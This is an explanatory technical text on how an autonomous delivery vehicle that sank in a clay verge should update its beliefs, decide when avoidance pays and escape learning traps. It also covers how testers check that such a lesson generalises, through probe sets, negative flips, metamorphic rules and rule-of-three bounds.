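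Bayes' rule updates each probability as follows:

new probability = prior × likelihood / sum of (prior × likelihood) over all explanations

The likelihood is the chance of the observation if a given explanation is true. For the sinking it is 0.8 under all five explanations, so the update leaves their probabilities unchanged. The vehicle has learned that some unpaved ground can trap it, but its estimate of which ground will do so still depends entirely on the priors.

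A new patch of dry brown clay is dangerous if the cause was brown ground or speed, so the chance of sinking there at the same speed is (0.15 + 0.20) × 0.8 = 0.28.

Now suppose the vehicle crosses dry brown clay at the same speed and does not sink. A safe crossing has a likelihood of 1 under the exact-spot, wet-clay and wet-ground explanations, and 0.2 under the other two. The probability that brown ground was the cause falls from 0.15 to 0.04, and the probability that speed was the cause falls from 0.20 to 0.06. The probability for wet clay rises from 0.30 to 0.42.

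| New patch, at the same speed | Chance of sinking after the incident | After one safe crossing of dry brown clay | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet brown clay in another village | 64% | 58% | 56% |
| Wet grey clay | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| Dry brown clay | 28% | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| Wet grey gravel | 28% | 21% | 19% |
| Dry grey gravel | 16% | 4.4% | 1.0% |

One uneventful crossing did more than the sinking to distinguish between the possible explanations. It makes dry clay and dry gravel look much safer and wet grey clay slightly more dangerous, as a tester would hope. Shepard and Kannappan saw a similar effect in a small simulated network that learned about a row of 20 stimuli. After they trained it to respond to stimuli 10 and 12, using stimulus 9 as the only kind of counterexample made the response drop sharply at that boundary.

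The vehicle's speed during the crossing also matters. If it had crept over the dry clay, the crossing would have been no evidence against the speed explanation, and the risk at the original speed would still be about 21%. An engineer who wants to separate the explanations has to choose the comparison carefully when testing whether a change carries over.

The result is also sensitive to the priors. If the engineers had given brown ground and speed priors of only 0.01 each, the risk on dry clay would have been 1.6% straight after the incident, before any further crossing. A company would have good reason to choose low values, because its vehicles would have crossed plenty of dry brown verges before one sank. A failure memory like the one in DriveVLA-M0 stores only the scenes that went badly, so it discards the safe crossings that narrow down the explanation.

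### When avoidance pays

A probability does not settle what the vehicle should do. It should avoid a patch when

chance of harm × cost of harm > cost of the detour

so the threshold is the cost of a detour divided by the cost of an incident. If a sinking, with its tow truck and late parcels, costs 50 times as much as a detour, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%.

Every patch in the table is above 2% after the incident. Even for dry gravel, at 16%, the expected loss from driving across is equivalent to 0.16 × 50 = 8 detours, so the vehicle should go round. Avoiding dry gravel is the right decision given what the vehicle knows, even though it is over-generalisation given the actual conditions. A tester who finds a vehicle avoiding too much therefore can't infer that its learning is broken, because it may have learned sensibly from very little evidence.

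Slowing down might be less disruptive than staying away. At a crawl, dry gravel is safe under all five explanations, including the speed explanation. Dry brown clay would still carry a risk of 0.15 × 0.8 = 12%.

The threshold also depends on the situation. When a lorry is coming and there is no way round, the alternative to the verge is to stop in the lane. If stopping is as bad as ten detours, the threshold rises to 20% and the vehicle should use the dry gravel after all. A cost map can represent this change, which a single "avoid" label cannot, provided its penalties are in the same units as the planner's other penalties.

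The estimated risk on dry clay is 7.8% after one safe crossing, which is still too high for the vehicle to use it, and 1.7% after two, which is low enough. The vehicle therefore needs two safe crossings to learn that dry clay is worth using, but its own rule prevents it from making the first.

### Why the mistake can last

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, the organisation theorists Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards would not sit on a cold one either. Their argument is theoretical and applies to any process that repeats what has worked. A learner that overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, but a learner that underrates an option stops choosing it, so nothing corrects the error. This biases the learner against risky or new options, even when it has no dislike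 of risk itself.

Suppose a certain kind of verge traps a vehicle once in every 100 uses. This 1% risk is below the threshold, so the verge is worth using. But if each vehicle stops using such verges after it first sinks, about 63% of the vehicles (1 − 0.99^100) will have stopped by the time each has had 100 chances to use one. Ordinary bad luck will have led them all to make the same mistake of avoiding verges that are worth using. Vehicles that haven't sunk use the verges no more than before, so they don't offset this error.

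A planner that penalises ground without forbidding it, as SALON's did with grass, is only partly protected from the bias. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell proves that the bias remains even when a learner still chooses the suspect option, but less often. Denrell also finds that most Bayesian learners underestimate an option's value, so careful probability calculations alone do not remove the problem.

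People do not always behave this way. In Biele, Erev and Ert's *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, participants chose repeatedly between options whose payoffs kept changing, and the typical participant did not become risk averse. The researchers explain these choices with a model in which people rely on small samples of past experience. That seems to fit Denrell and March's finding that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning weakens the effect. A vehicle that stores its incidents perfectly lacks the protection that imprecise or forgetful learning gives.

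### Learning traps

The hot stove effect needs some randomness, since the stove is only sometimes hot. The clay may be closer to a case where nothing is random and the learner has settled on too simple a rule. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call this kind of false belief, which survives extensive experience, a learning trap.

*Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) describes the 2018 experiments. Players decide whether to collect honey from cartoon bees that vary in four features, such as the number of legs and the pattern on the body. Only two of the features matter, and the quarter of bees with one combination of those two are dangerous. A player loses 3 points for collecting from a dangerous bee and earns 1 point for collecting from any other. A player who avoids a bee neither gains nor loses points, and in the main condition does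 not find out whether it was dangerous.

In *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024), only about 20% of players learned the combination of features that marked a bee as dangerous, and about 45% settled on one feature. For example, if only spotted six-legged bees are dangerous, a player who avoids every six-legged bee avoids 8 of the 16 kinds, four of which are harmless. Over one round of all 16 bees, this player earns 8 points and a player with the right rule earns 12. Neither gets stung, so the first player has no reason to suspect a mistake. When players also saw the truth about the bees they had avoided, most found the right rule.

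Sinking in wet clay has the same structure, with "wet" and "clay" as the two features. A vehicle that then avoids all clay will never sink in clay again, so it could keep detouring around dry clay for as long as it is in service.

The finding is fairly solid. Rich and Gureckis tried several interventions they expected to help, and people still fell into the trap. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *The limits of learning*, lists two successful replications, one with a somewhat smaller effect than the original (0.46 versus 0.60 standard deviations).

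Li and colleagues ran the game again with 215 adults and added a version with reversed payoffs, where three quarters of the bees were dangerous. In the final test, the odds of using the full rule instead of a single feature were about eight times higher in that version than in the original. Li and colleagues suggest that frequent losses make people pay more attention and explore more combinations. Driving resembles the original version, since most ground is safe and vehicles rarely sink. If vehicles learn at all like people, they are most likely to learn a single feature instead of the full rule when incidents are rare.

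Whether they do is less certain, because all of these players were human. The nearest evidence on machines is a simulation in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015). The simulation used a standard model of how people learn categories, which gradually puts more weight on the features that seem useful. The model fell into the trap only when it both learned which features to ignore and got feedback only on what it approached. With feedback on everything, learning which features to ignore improved its results. Neural networks in vehicles also learn to rely on some features more than others, so the trap is plausible for them, but a test on a vehicle would be much better evidence.

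The harm from learning only from what one approaches can also be modest. In an accompanying experiment with 101 people, those who saw every outcome chose correctly on 81.5% of the test trials, compared with 71.5% for those who saw outcomes only when they approached. The two groups did not differ significantly in the points they earned on the test, partly because a few of the fully informed players approached nearly everything and lost points. An operator might reasonably prefer a vehicle that takes needless detours to one that has learned about clay in general but keeps driving into it.

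### Trying the ground again

The direct remedy is to send the vehicle back onto ground it avoids, which can be worthwhile even if it risks sinking. Suppose the vehicle starts using dry clay at its usual speed and gives up if it sinks. On the priors above, there is a 65% chance that dry clay is safe, in which case every crossing saves a detour. There is a 35% chance that it is unsafe, in which case the vehicle soon sinks, which is as bad as 50 detours, when it could have taken one. The expected loss is 0.35 × 49, or about 17 detours, so the experiment is worthwhile if the vehicle will meet dry clay more than about 17 / 0.65 = 26 times. A vehicle that crosses clay country daily will do so within a month, but one that passes through twice a year should keep taking the detour.

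The calculation changes a lot if failure does little harm. An operator could test an empty vehicle on a clay verge near the depot, with a winch standing by. But the company would learn little from an empty vehicle at low speed about a full one at normal speed, and the more an engineer does to make the trial safe, the less it resembles the incident. If a mistake could injure people, no number of saved detours would justify trials in traffic, so only test tracks and simulation remain.

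In the 2015 simulation, no trap formed when Rich and Gureckis gave the model the same amount of feedback as before but spread it over the bees at random. The model had previously lacked information about the bees it had decided to avoid. A re-testing programme should therefore spend most of its trials on situations the vehicle has learned to avoid, though the number of trials needed is a separate calculation. Children seem to do something like this unprompted. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap, and learned its true structure better.

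### Borrowing experience from other vehicles

Other vehicles in the fleet can supply the missing crossings at no extra risk. If two of them have driven on dry brown clay at normal speed without trouble, their records lower the risk estimate from 28% to 1.7%, provided both vehicles weigh about the same as the one that sank.

Reports of further sinkings also help. They all come from dangerous ground, so if all wet ground were dangerous, they should include wet gravel and wet grass. Reports that are all from wet clay therefore favour the narrower explanation, that only wet clay is dangerous. Ground the vehicle meets on its rounds isn't selected for being dangerous, so it doesn't favour an explanation for being narrow. Suppose wet clay makes up a quarter of the wet unpaved ground the fleet uses, and three more vehicles report sinking, all in wet clay. The likelihood of that is 1 if only wet clay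 is dangerous, and (1/4)³ = 1/64 if all wet ground is. The wet-clay explanation began with twice the prior probability of the wet-ground one, so it is now 128 times as probable. Three reports from different kinds of wet ground would have favoured the wet-ground explanation instead.

How much vehicles learn from each other's incidents depends on what they share. Budiono and colleagues let trapped players watch a partner's choices, but not the results. In their second experiment, the partner was a program that followed the right rule. A third of the 25 trapped players who watched it found the rule, compared with none of the 19 who kept playing alone. A partner stuck on the other single feature gave no significant help, even though it kept approaching the bees that the trapped player wrongly avoided. *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis,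 2025) reports that most trapped players again stayed trapped after watching an ideal partner, mainly because they had trouble working out the partner's rule from its choices. Vehicles could avoid this problem by exchanging records of the ground, the speed and how the wheels moved.

If a vehicle that sank in clay sends the others only its conclusion, "avoid clay", the fleet also stops crossing dry clay and no longer gathers the evidence that would correct the rule. The operator could add an instruction to keep using dry verges, but only if someone had already guessed that wetness was the cause.

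### Asking a person

The technician who tows the vehicle out can see that the clay is soaked. Suppose technicians name the true cause 90% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other four causes at random. If this technician blames wet clay, the probability of that explanation rises from 0.30 to 0.94, and the risk on dry brown clay falls from 28% to 2.4%. The technician's report lowers the risk more than a safe crossing would, but not quite enough to reopen dry clay.

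A technician can judge the cause in a few minutes, but the judgement depends on the technician looking. Somebody who towed four vehicles out of wet clay last week may blame the clay without checking the tyres, and the company would then be treating a habitual assumption as if it were 90% reliable. A person could also visit verges that the vehicle has avoided and test them with a rod, which corresponds to the condition in which most bee players found the right rule. This would be accurate but slow, and the company would have to pay for a trip to every verge.

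### Letting the lesson expire

Giving a lesson an expiry date requires no staff or other vehicles. After a set time, the vehicle drops the lesson, tries the ground again and relearns. openpilot does this with tyre stiffness, but restarting a stiffness estimate does little harm, whereas a vehicle that sinks has to be towed.

Denrell and March describe a general trade-off in which protecting a learner against rejecting good options makes it more likely to persist with bad ones. If the lesson about clay was right and the vehicle forgets it every month, it could sink about 12 times a year, which counts as much as 600 detours. If the lesson was wrong and the vehicle meets dry clay once a day, forgetting it after the first month saves about 335 detours in the first year. With these figures, forgetting the lesson monthly is better than keeping it only if the lesson is wrong more than about 64% of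 the time.

A rule based on rainfall would reopen the verge to vehicles at a better time than one based on a date, because clay dries out in a warm week and stays soft through a wet winter. But an engineer writing that rule has to assume that water was the cause, and if the real cause was a badly filled trench, the verge will be just as soft in dry weather.

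## How testers check that a change carries over to similar conditions

All five explanations of why the delivery vehicle sank into the verge rule out repeating the same manoeuvre there, so staying off that verge does not show which lesson the vehicle learned. A useful test includes cases where the explanations imply different behaviour. Testers can sort these cases into probe sets, each chosen to reveal one kind of right or wrong generalisation. They then run every case twice, once with a copy of the software saved before the incident and once with the changed software.

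Four probe sets cover the main possibilities for the clay:

- **Incident repeated:** the same soaked verge, with a lorry coming the other way.
- **Same danger, different appearance:** soaked clay that is grey, lies under leaves or grass, or appears in poor light.
- **Similar appearance, no danger:** the same reddish clay after two dry weeks, firm brown gravel, or a wet lay-by paved in red brick.
- **Unrelated driving:** roundabouts, pedestrians, snow-covered slopes and anything else that has nothing to do with verges.

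To pass a dangerous case, the vehicle has to keep its wheels off the soft ground and still let the lorry by, for example by waiting at a firm passing place. In a look-alike case, it has to pull over as it did before, so a vehicle that stops in the lane whenever it sees a verge would fail every look-alike case.

### Scoring the four sets

Testers check how many of the old failures in the two dangerous sets the change fixed, and how much of the old good driving in the two safe sets it preserved.

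score on a dangerous set = cases failed before and passed after / cases failed before

score on a safe set = cases passed before and passed after / cases passed before

Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026), in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, score corrections to medical image models in much the same way. The table applies the formulas to invented results. The old software sinks in all 40 dangerous cases and passes all 120 safe ones. (How many cases a real test needs is a separate question.)

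| What the vehicle learned to avoid | Incident repeated | Same danger, different appearance | Similar appearance, no danger | Unrelated driving | All cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0/20 | 0/20 | 20/20 | 100/100 | 75% |
| That one verge | 20/20 | 0/20 | 20/20 | 100/100 | 88% |
| All unpaved ground | 20/20 | 20/20 | 0/20 | 97/100 | 86% |
| Brown ground, with forgetting | 20/20 | 2/20 | 1/20 | 61/100 | 53% |
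| Soaked clay | 20/20 | 18/20 | 19/20 | 100/100 | 98% |

Every vehicle that learned anything scores 100% when the original incident is repeated. But the one that learned to avoid brown ground fails most of the other tests: it still sinks in grey clay, refuses to drive on dry reddish clay, and drives worse on snow than it did before. The overall pass rate is also a poor guide to what a vehicle learned. The vehicle that learned to avoid one verge generalised too little and the one that learned to avoid all unpaved ground generalised too much, yet their pass rates differ by only two points.

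A pass-to-fail case, also called a negative flip, is one that the old version passed and the changed version fails. The vehicle that avoids brown ground has 58 of these, 19 among the look-alikes and 39 in unrelated driving. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides such cases by the total number of tests, which gives 58/160, or 36%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), which studies updates to language models, divides by the number of cases that the old version got right, which gives 58/120, or 48%. Two published rates are therefore directly comparable only if their denominators are defined the same way.

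An average can hide these flips. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test in which a video model judges which of two clips is physically possible. When the researchers fixed a fault in the software that ran the tests, 11 of 506 results changed. Five got worse and six got better, so accuracy moved by only 0.2 points. The model's weights had stayed the same. Testers who change the test software between the "before" and "after" runs may therefore blame the vehicle for flips that they caused themselves.

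A vehicle that learns online can also learn from its test drives. A few safe crossings of dry clay could teach it what the test is meant to check, so testers should switch learning off or restore the saved software before every case. They should also run the old version twice and compare the results, because any flips between those runs are noise.

Testing a change under many similar conditions takes a long time. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) examines offline updates to two driver-assistance functions. The full suite of 224 tests takes 59 hours of simulation, and the five updates can combine into 11 new configurations, so testing every configuration would take 649 hours, or 27 days. A vehicle that learns online and has to be ready by its next delivery could probably run only a few of its tests on board. It would make sense to start with the repeat of the incident and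 the conditions most similar to it.

### Three meanings of "similar"

Testers need a definition of similarity to sort cases into these sets, and their choice can reverse the result. Suppose the changed vehicle avoids dry reddish clay but drives onto soaked grey clay. Testers who define similarity by appearance expect it to avoid the reddish clay, which looks like the scene of the incident, and to treat the grey clay as before, so it passes both cases. Testers who define similarity by physical cause expect the opposite, so it fails both.

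A third definition of similarity uses the model's own features, the internal numbers by which a network represents a scene. A computer can use them to measure the distance between any two scenes without soil samples or human judgement. But the vehicle may use the same features to decide what to avoid, so it would score well on scenes whose features are close to those of the incident, even if the features did not represent water.

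Zhu and colleagues found that medical image models represent features in a narrow region, which makes it hard to correct one concept without disturbing others. Some of the correction methods they tested apply a stored fix only when a new case falls within a set distance of the old one. The best distance differed greatly between models, so a distance that works for one model may not work for another.

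Testers should use physical cause to set the right answer for each case, because it determines whether the wheels sink. The other definitions of similarity help testers find difficult cases. The hardest are soaked verges that the model places far from the incident and firm verges that it places close to it. The dry and soaked verges in the earlier failure-memory example are such a pair.

If nobody knows why the wheels sank, testers cannot yet say which cases share the danger. They can still build a small set of test cases for each plausible cause and see which cause the vehicle's behaviour fits. The results show developers what the vehicle learned, and inspecting the verge can then establish whether that was correct.

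### Finding where avoidance begins

Probe sets show whether a vehicle avoids a particular verge, but not how close it was to making the opposite choice. To measure that, testers can raise the water content of the clay in steps, keeping the verge, light, speed, load and oncoming lorry the same, and note the level at which the vehicle no longer pulls over. They find the physical limit separately by driving the same vehicle onto prepared plots with a winch attached.

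margin = water content at which the vehicle sinks − water content at which it begins to avoid

Suppose the vehicle sinks once water makes up 28% of the clay's weight. If it starts avoiding clay at 24%, the margin is 4 points, which seems reasonable because it has to judge wetness from a camera. If it starts at 12%, it avoids a lot of firm ground. If it starts at 31%, the margin is −3 points and the vehicle will drive onto clay that cannot hold it.

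Varying a factor that should make no difference is just as informative. Testers can hold the clay's water content at a safe 10% and gradually change its colour from grey to red. If the vehicle starts refusing to cross as the clay gets redder, it has learned to avoid the colour.

Wang, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *GSRAIN*, ran a sweep of this kind on UniAD, a driving model that did not learn during the test. They added simulated rain to a scene in which another car cuts in. UniAD avoided a collision in clear weather and at 1.2 millimetres of rain an hour, but collided at 8.5 and at 12. Its limit in that scene is therefore between 1.2 and 8.5 millimetres an hour, and a finer sweep could narrow that range.

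In a second scene, with a stationary car ahead, UniAD never collided, and it came closest to doing so at a rain setting of 8.5 millimetres instead of 12. With one result per setting, that could be chance, or it could mean that more rain does not always make the driving worse. Testers who look for the limit by repeatedly halving the interval assume that behaviour switches only once, so they should first test widely spaced settings across the whole range.

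Varying one factor at a time also misses failures that depend on a combination of factors. An empty van might sink in clay at 28% water, and a fully loaded one at 24%. If the van learns to avoid clay from 26% water upwards, whatever its load, it is safe when empty but sinks when full in clay between 24% and 26%. Tests with an empty van would not reveal this. Testing every combination takes many more runs, but testers can save some by concentrating them near the physical limit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing close to safety boundaries and recording the conditions of each failure so that engineers can identify its type.

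### Rules that need no right answer

Metamorphic testing checks that the outputs for two related cases have the expected relation to each other, so testers do not need to know the correct output for either. For example, engineers may not know what penalty a planner should give to 20 centimetres of standing water, but they can require that it be no lower than the penalty for 10 centimetres, because deeper water must never make the vehicle more willing to enter. A program that calculates sines can be tested the same way, by checking that sin(x) equals sin(x + 2π).

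For water depth, testers can measure how badly a planner breaks the rule:

violation = max(0, penalty for shallower water − penalty for deeper water)

The penalty for a flooded dip must not fall as the water gets deeper. If the planner gives a penalty of 30 at 10 centimetres and 22 at 20 centimetres, it violates this rule by 8. Likewise, adding water to the clay verge or load to the vehicle must not lower the verge's penalty, while changing only the clay's colour should leave it about the same.

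The method also works for comparing two versions of a system. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, took a driving model called InterFuser and retrained it on extra data, so their evidence concerns an offline update. They used 11 rules. Some require the car to slow down, for instance when rain starts or a pedestrian appears at the roadside. Others require the steering to stay the same, for instance when the obstacle it is avoiding changes size. A search program then looked for scenes with the largest value of

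difference = |max(violation by new version, 0) − max(violation by old version, 0)|

Their combined data contained 2,573 pairs of scenes, and the two versions differed on 1,967 of them. The search was designed to find differences, so this doesn't show that the versions differ on three quarters of ordinary driving. The simulator's results varied slightly between runs, so the team ran promising cases three times and took the median. The formula doesn't distinguish improvements from deteriorations, so testers looking for deteriorations must record which version did worse, as the team did in its later analysis.

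The GSRAIN results show how a rule that rain should lower speed could give an early warning. In the cut-in scene with heavy rain, UniAD drove faster than in clear weather for about three seconds before it collided. Testers could detect this violation without knowing the right speed or waiting for a crash.

Engineers usually write these rules by hand. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to derive them from traffic rules, and three experts judged whether the derived rules matched the traffic rules. But traffic rules contain little about how soft a verge may be, so someone who knows about soil would probably have to write the rules for clay.

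Even rules that seem obvious can be wrong. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2021) gives a counterexample to the idea that driving more slowly is always safer. In a simplified braking system, a faster car gets closer to the obstacle, which triggers stronger braking and can make the faster car safer. Similarly, water softens clay, but damp sand is often firmer than dry sand, so a rule that more water never makes ground safer would penalise a vehicle that correctly judged damp sand to be safer than dry sand.

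Metamorphic rules also miss over-generalisation. A vehicle that gives every unpaved surface the same very high penalty passes all the rules about water, load and colour, because none of these factors changes the penalty. The look-alike set would reveal this error immediately.

### Building scenarios from real failures

The set with the same danger and a different appearance is the hardest to build, because testers have to vary the incident without removing its cause. Several groups now use language models to write variants. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works, starting from 30 failures in simulation. For each failure, their system describes the cause, such as another vehicle partly blocking the planned route. A language model then proposes changes to the weather, route or other traffic that should leave the cause intact, and fixed rules turn each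 proposal into a scene the simulator can run.

Of the 180 variants in the main comparison, 94 produced some kind of failure. Two reviewers confirmed that 65 of the 180 preserved the original cause. The cause was partly preserved or in doubt in another 34, and was not preserved in 81. If the team had accepted every variant that ended in a failure, at least 29 of the 94 would not have clearly tested the original danger. In one case, a language model given only the information that the original failure was a collision produced a scene in which the car ran a red light instead.

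Describing the cause of a failure to the language models seems to help a little. They produced 53 confirmed variants out of 180 without the description and 65 with it, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.10). Counting partial matches, they produced 80 without it and 99 with it, which is harder to explain by chance (p = 0.01). Nine of the 30 failures yielded no confirmed variant at first, and all nine involved more than one kind of failure, such as a collision and a lane violation. The team made another 132 attempts on these nine, feeding back what had gone wrong, and recovered three.

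In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) start from crashes that companies reported to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. They sort the reports by type of road, the movements of the two vehicles and whether there were roadworks. A language model rewrites each chosen description so that the simulator can reproduce it, and then sets the positions and speeds. Of 20 scenarios, 17 matched their intended category completely. In the simulations, the driver often hit traffic cones, even though only 9 of the 235 crashes the team used involved roadworks.

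But 235 is about a tenth of the 2,295 crashes in the data. The team removed reports without a public description, then those in which a vehicle did anything other than go straight or turn. Some scenes are also only loosely based on real crashes. One group of reports contained no useful description, so the language model invented a plausible crash. The system also moves vehicles closer together, which makes the tests harder but less faithful to the record.

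This method would be a poor fit for a van that sinks into a verge, because its categories assume a second vehicle and leave out ground conditions. Zheng and colleagues describe a system called SAFE that extracts environmental conditions and causes from both the text and the sketches in accident reports. SAFE is closer to what the delivery company needs, provided the report includes how wet the clay was.

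### Borrowing measures from edits to language models

Researchers who correct single mistakes in language models face a similar problem and have settled on three measures. *BalancEdit* (2025) defines these measures for models that handle both text and images. Reliability is whether the edited model gives the new answer on the case that prompted the edit. Generality is whether it also gives that answer on related cases, such as a rephrased question or a similar image. Locality is whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

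These correspond to three of the four probe sets, but not the look-alike set. In *ADS-Edit*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) unintentionally show why this omission matters. They edited general-purpose models to correct the models' answers about driving scenes. A method called GRACE, which stores each correction and applies it only to very similar inputs, fixed 100% of the edited cases but only 28% of those with a similar scene. It also scored 100% for locality, but the locality questions were about general knowledge and everyday photographs, so they could not show whether an edit had worsened the model's judgement of a different road scene.

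Zhu and colleagues came closer to a look-alike test by asking the same question about a different medical image, and by asking other questions about the same image. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, was best at fixing the original mistake and usually did well on related cases, but it often broke correct answers to other questions about the same image. Methods that store corrections separately broke fewer correct answers but carried over less well to related cases. BalancEdit, which had the best overall results on most models, decides how widely to apply each correction using a rephrased question, where the answer should change, and a black image, where it should not. For the clay, a photograph of the same verge when dry would be a far more demanding test than a black image.

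High scores in model editing need checking because many benchmarks give the model the correct earlier words of an answer while grading each next word. When *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) made models write whole answers without this help, typical scores fell from about 96% to 44% on one benchmark and 39% on another. The open-loop test is a close equivalent in driving. It compares a planned path with a recording without letting the plan affect what happens next. If the planner drifts slightly, the test returns it to the recorded position, so it never has to continue from its own mistake as a real vehicle would.

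The measures transfer to vehicles fairly well as a checklist but less well as scores. Someone editing a model knows the correct answer before making the edit, but a vehicle that has just sunk has no correct answer for where it should have pulled over. Locality also needs a looser definition for driving, because a path that shifts by ten centimetres is usually still fine. Testers therefore have to decide in advance how much change counts as a failure.

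### In simulation, on a track and on the road

Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed one testing expert at each of nine companies in six countries. The experts use simulation, test tracks and public roads to gather different kinds of evidence, and do not treat one as a substitute for another.

Simulation is best for sweeps and unrelated driving, because it can easily repeat a scene with one thing changed. It is useful for the clay only if the simulator reproduces how soft the ground is. The experts named materials and reflections among the things simulators reproduce poorly. A camera's best clue may be the sheen on wet clay, which is a reflection.

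On a track, the company can prepare two plots of the same clay, soak one and keep the other dry under a cover. With leaves on both, the vehicle has to tell them apart by something other than colour. This is the most direct test of what the vehicle learned, but preparing the ground is slow, so the company will have few cases. It can also use the results to check the simulator. If avoidance begins at 24% water on the track and 30% in simulation, the simulated sweeps are unreliable until someone explains the gap.

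Public roads present situations that testers did not think to build. It would be unreasonable to send vans onto soaked verges there, but the changed software can run in shadow mode, planning while the old software drives. Testers then count the places where the two plans differ, which is a good way to find needless avoidance in ordinary driving. Because the changed software's plans are not carried out, this open-loop test cannot show what the lorry driver would have done if the van had stopped in the lane.

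One of the nine experts interviewed warned that a model can behave differently once engineers convert and compress it for the vehicle's computer. Testers should therefore run at least some cases on the actual hardware, with the software state copied from the vehicle that learned. The sample is small, and the researchers found seven of the experts through their own contacts. None of the nine reported an established way to decide when a set of scenarios is complete enough.

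### Keeping the test separate from the lesson

Testers learn little about generalisation if they test a vehicle on the cases it learned from. Nagariya, Filev and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Autonomy*, avoided this problem when they tested an off-road planner that had learned from about five minutes of human driving in a simulator. They ranked the terrain, from best to worst, as mud, rock, water and impassable ground. During training, the human driver chose only between terrains next to each other in that ranking, such as mud and rock. They then tested the planner on other combinations, in patches of new shapes, and it coped with them.

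This result is reasonable evidence that the ranking carried over, but it doesn't show that the planner could recognise unfamiliar mud, because the test used the same four terrains and the simulator labelled every pixel for the planner.

This separation is easy to get wrong with driving recordings. At 10 images a second and 1 metre per second, about the rates in that study, successive images are 10 centimetres apart. If testers assign images to training and testing at random, nearly every test image will have a near-duplicate in the training data, and the vehicle could score well by remembering the verge. Testers should instead split the data by place and by day, so that the clay in the test comes from a village the vehicle has not learned from.

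The test cases can also influence development more gradually. For example, if the changed vehicle fails on leaf-covered clay, the developers might adjust the similarity threshold until it passes. Passing that test then no longer shows that the lesson carries over, because the system was tuned to it. The company needs a set of cases hidden from the developers, and it has to replace some of them each time the results lead to a change. When another van sinks, its recording can become a new case, as long as it goes into the hidden set before anyone trains on it.

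## How much evidence is enough to accept a change

If the changed vehicle gets through 20 hidden tests on soaked verges without sinking, it may have learned the right lesson, but the result does not rule out a failure rate of 10%. A vehicle that still sinks on one soaked verge in ten would pass all 20 tests about 12% of the time (0.9^20).

To find what a clean run does rule out, let p be the chance of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

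(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Twenty trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 15% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, or about 470 trials if the vehicle fails once.

The failure rate also depends on which scenarios are tested. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define it as the chance of failure in a scenario picked at random from those the vehicle will meet in service. Suppose 2% of the places where the van pulls over are soaked verges, and it sinks on 10% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.001, or 0.3%. In 300 pull-overs on its ordinary rounds, it would meet only about six soaked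 verges and have a 41% chance of never sinking. Tests on soaked verges alone would expose this fault quickly but miss faults elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues show that choosing cases by category works better when failures cluster in a category that is rare in service, while random sampling works better when they cluster in a common one.

An upper bound on a failure rate can mislead when used as an estimate. With the earlier costs, the van should use dry clay if the risk of sinking is below 2%. After 60 clean crossings the upper bound is still 5%, so a van that relied on it would keep taking detours. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such caution can lead to bad decisions later. If every failure rate was considered equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after those crossings is 1/62, or 1.6%, which is low enough to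 use the clay. Another common prior for expressing ignorance gives 0.8%. Because such priors can give different answers, Winkler and his colleagues recommend building the prior from what is already known. A prior built this way suits a decision about detours, but where a mistake could injure someone, a bound is easier to defend because nobody has to agree on a prior.

### Three hundred passes over one patch

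Driving the van 300 times over one patch of clay verge is weak evidence that it sinks in fewer than 1% of the clay verges it now classifies as firm. If the patch holds the first time, it will probably hold the next time too, because the soil, slope and water are nearly the same. The wheels may also pack the clay down, making the ground firmer for later passes.

Statisticians correct for this with a correlation r, which is 0 if passes over the same patch are independent and 1 if they always end the same way. With m passes on each patch,

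effective trials = total passes / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The table shows the upper bound after 300 clean passes. It uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because 3/n is too high when n is small.

| How the tester spreads 300 passes | Upper bound if r = 0.5 | Upper bound if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 on one patch | 78% | 95% |
| 30 on each of 10 patches | 14% | 26% |
| 5 on each of 60 patches | 3.0% | 4.9% |
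| 1 on each of 300 patches | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A clean run gives no information about r, because there are no failures to compare. Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues (2017) had this problem in *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*. Children in three dental trials received an average of 4.2 treatments each, and none had a related adverse event. The researchers therefore reported bounds for several values of r, from 0.035% if treatments of the same child were independent to 0.148% if each child always reacted the same way. Vehicle testers could also report bounds for several values of r.

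If the van learns something during the 300 trials, its failure rate may change, so the count starts again unless the developers can show that what it learned does not affect its behaviour on verges.

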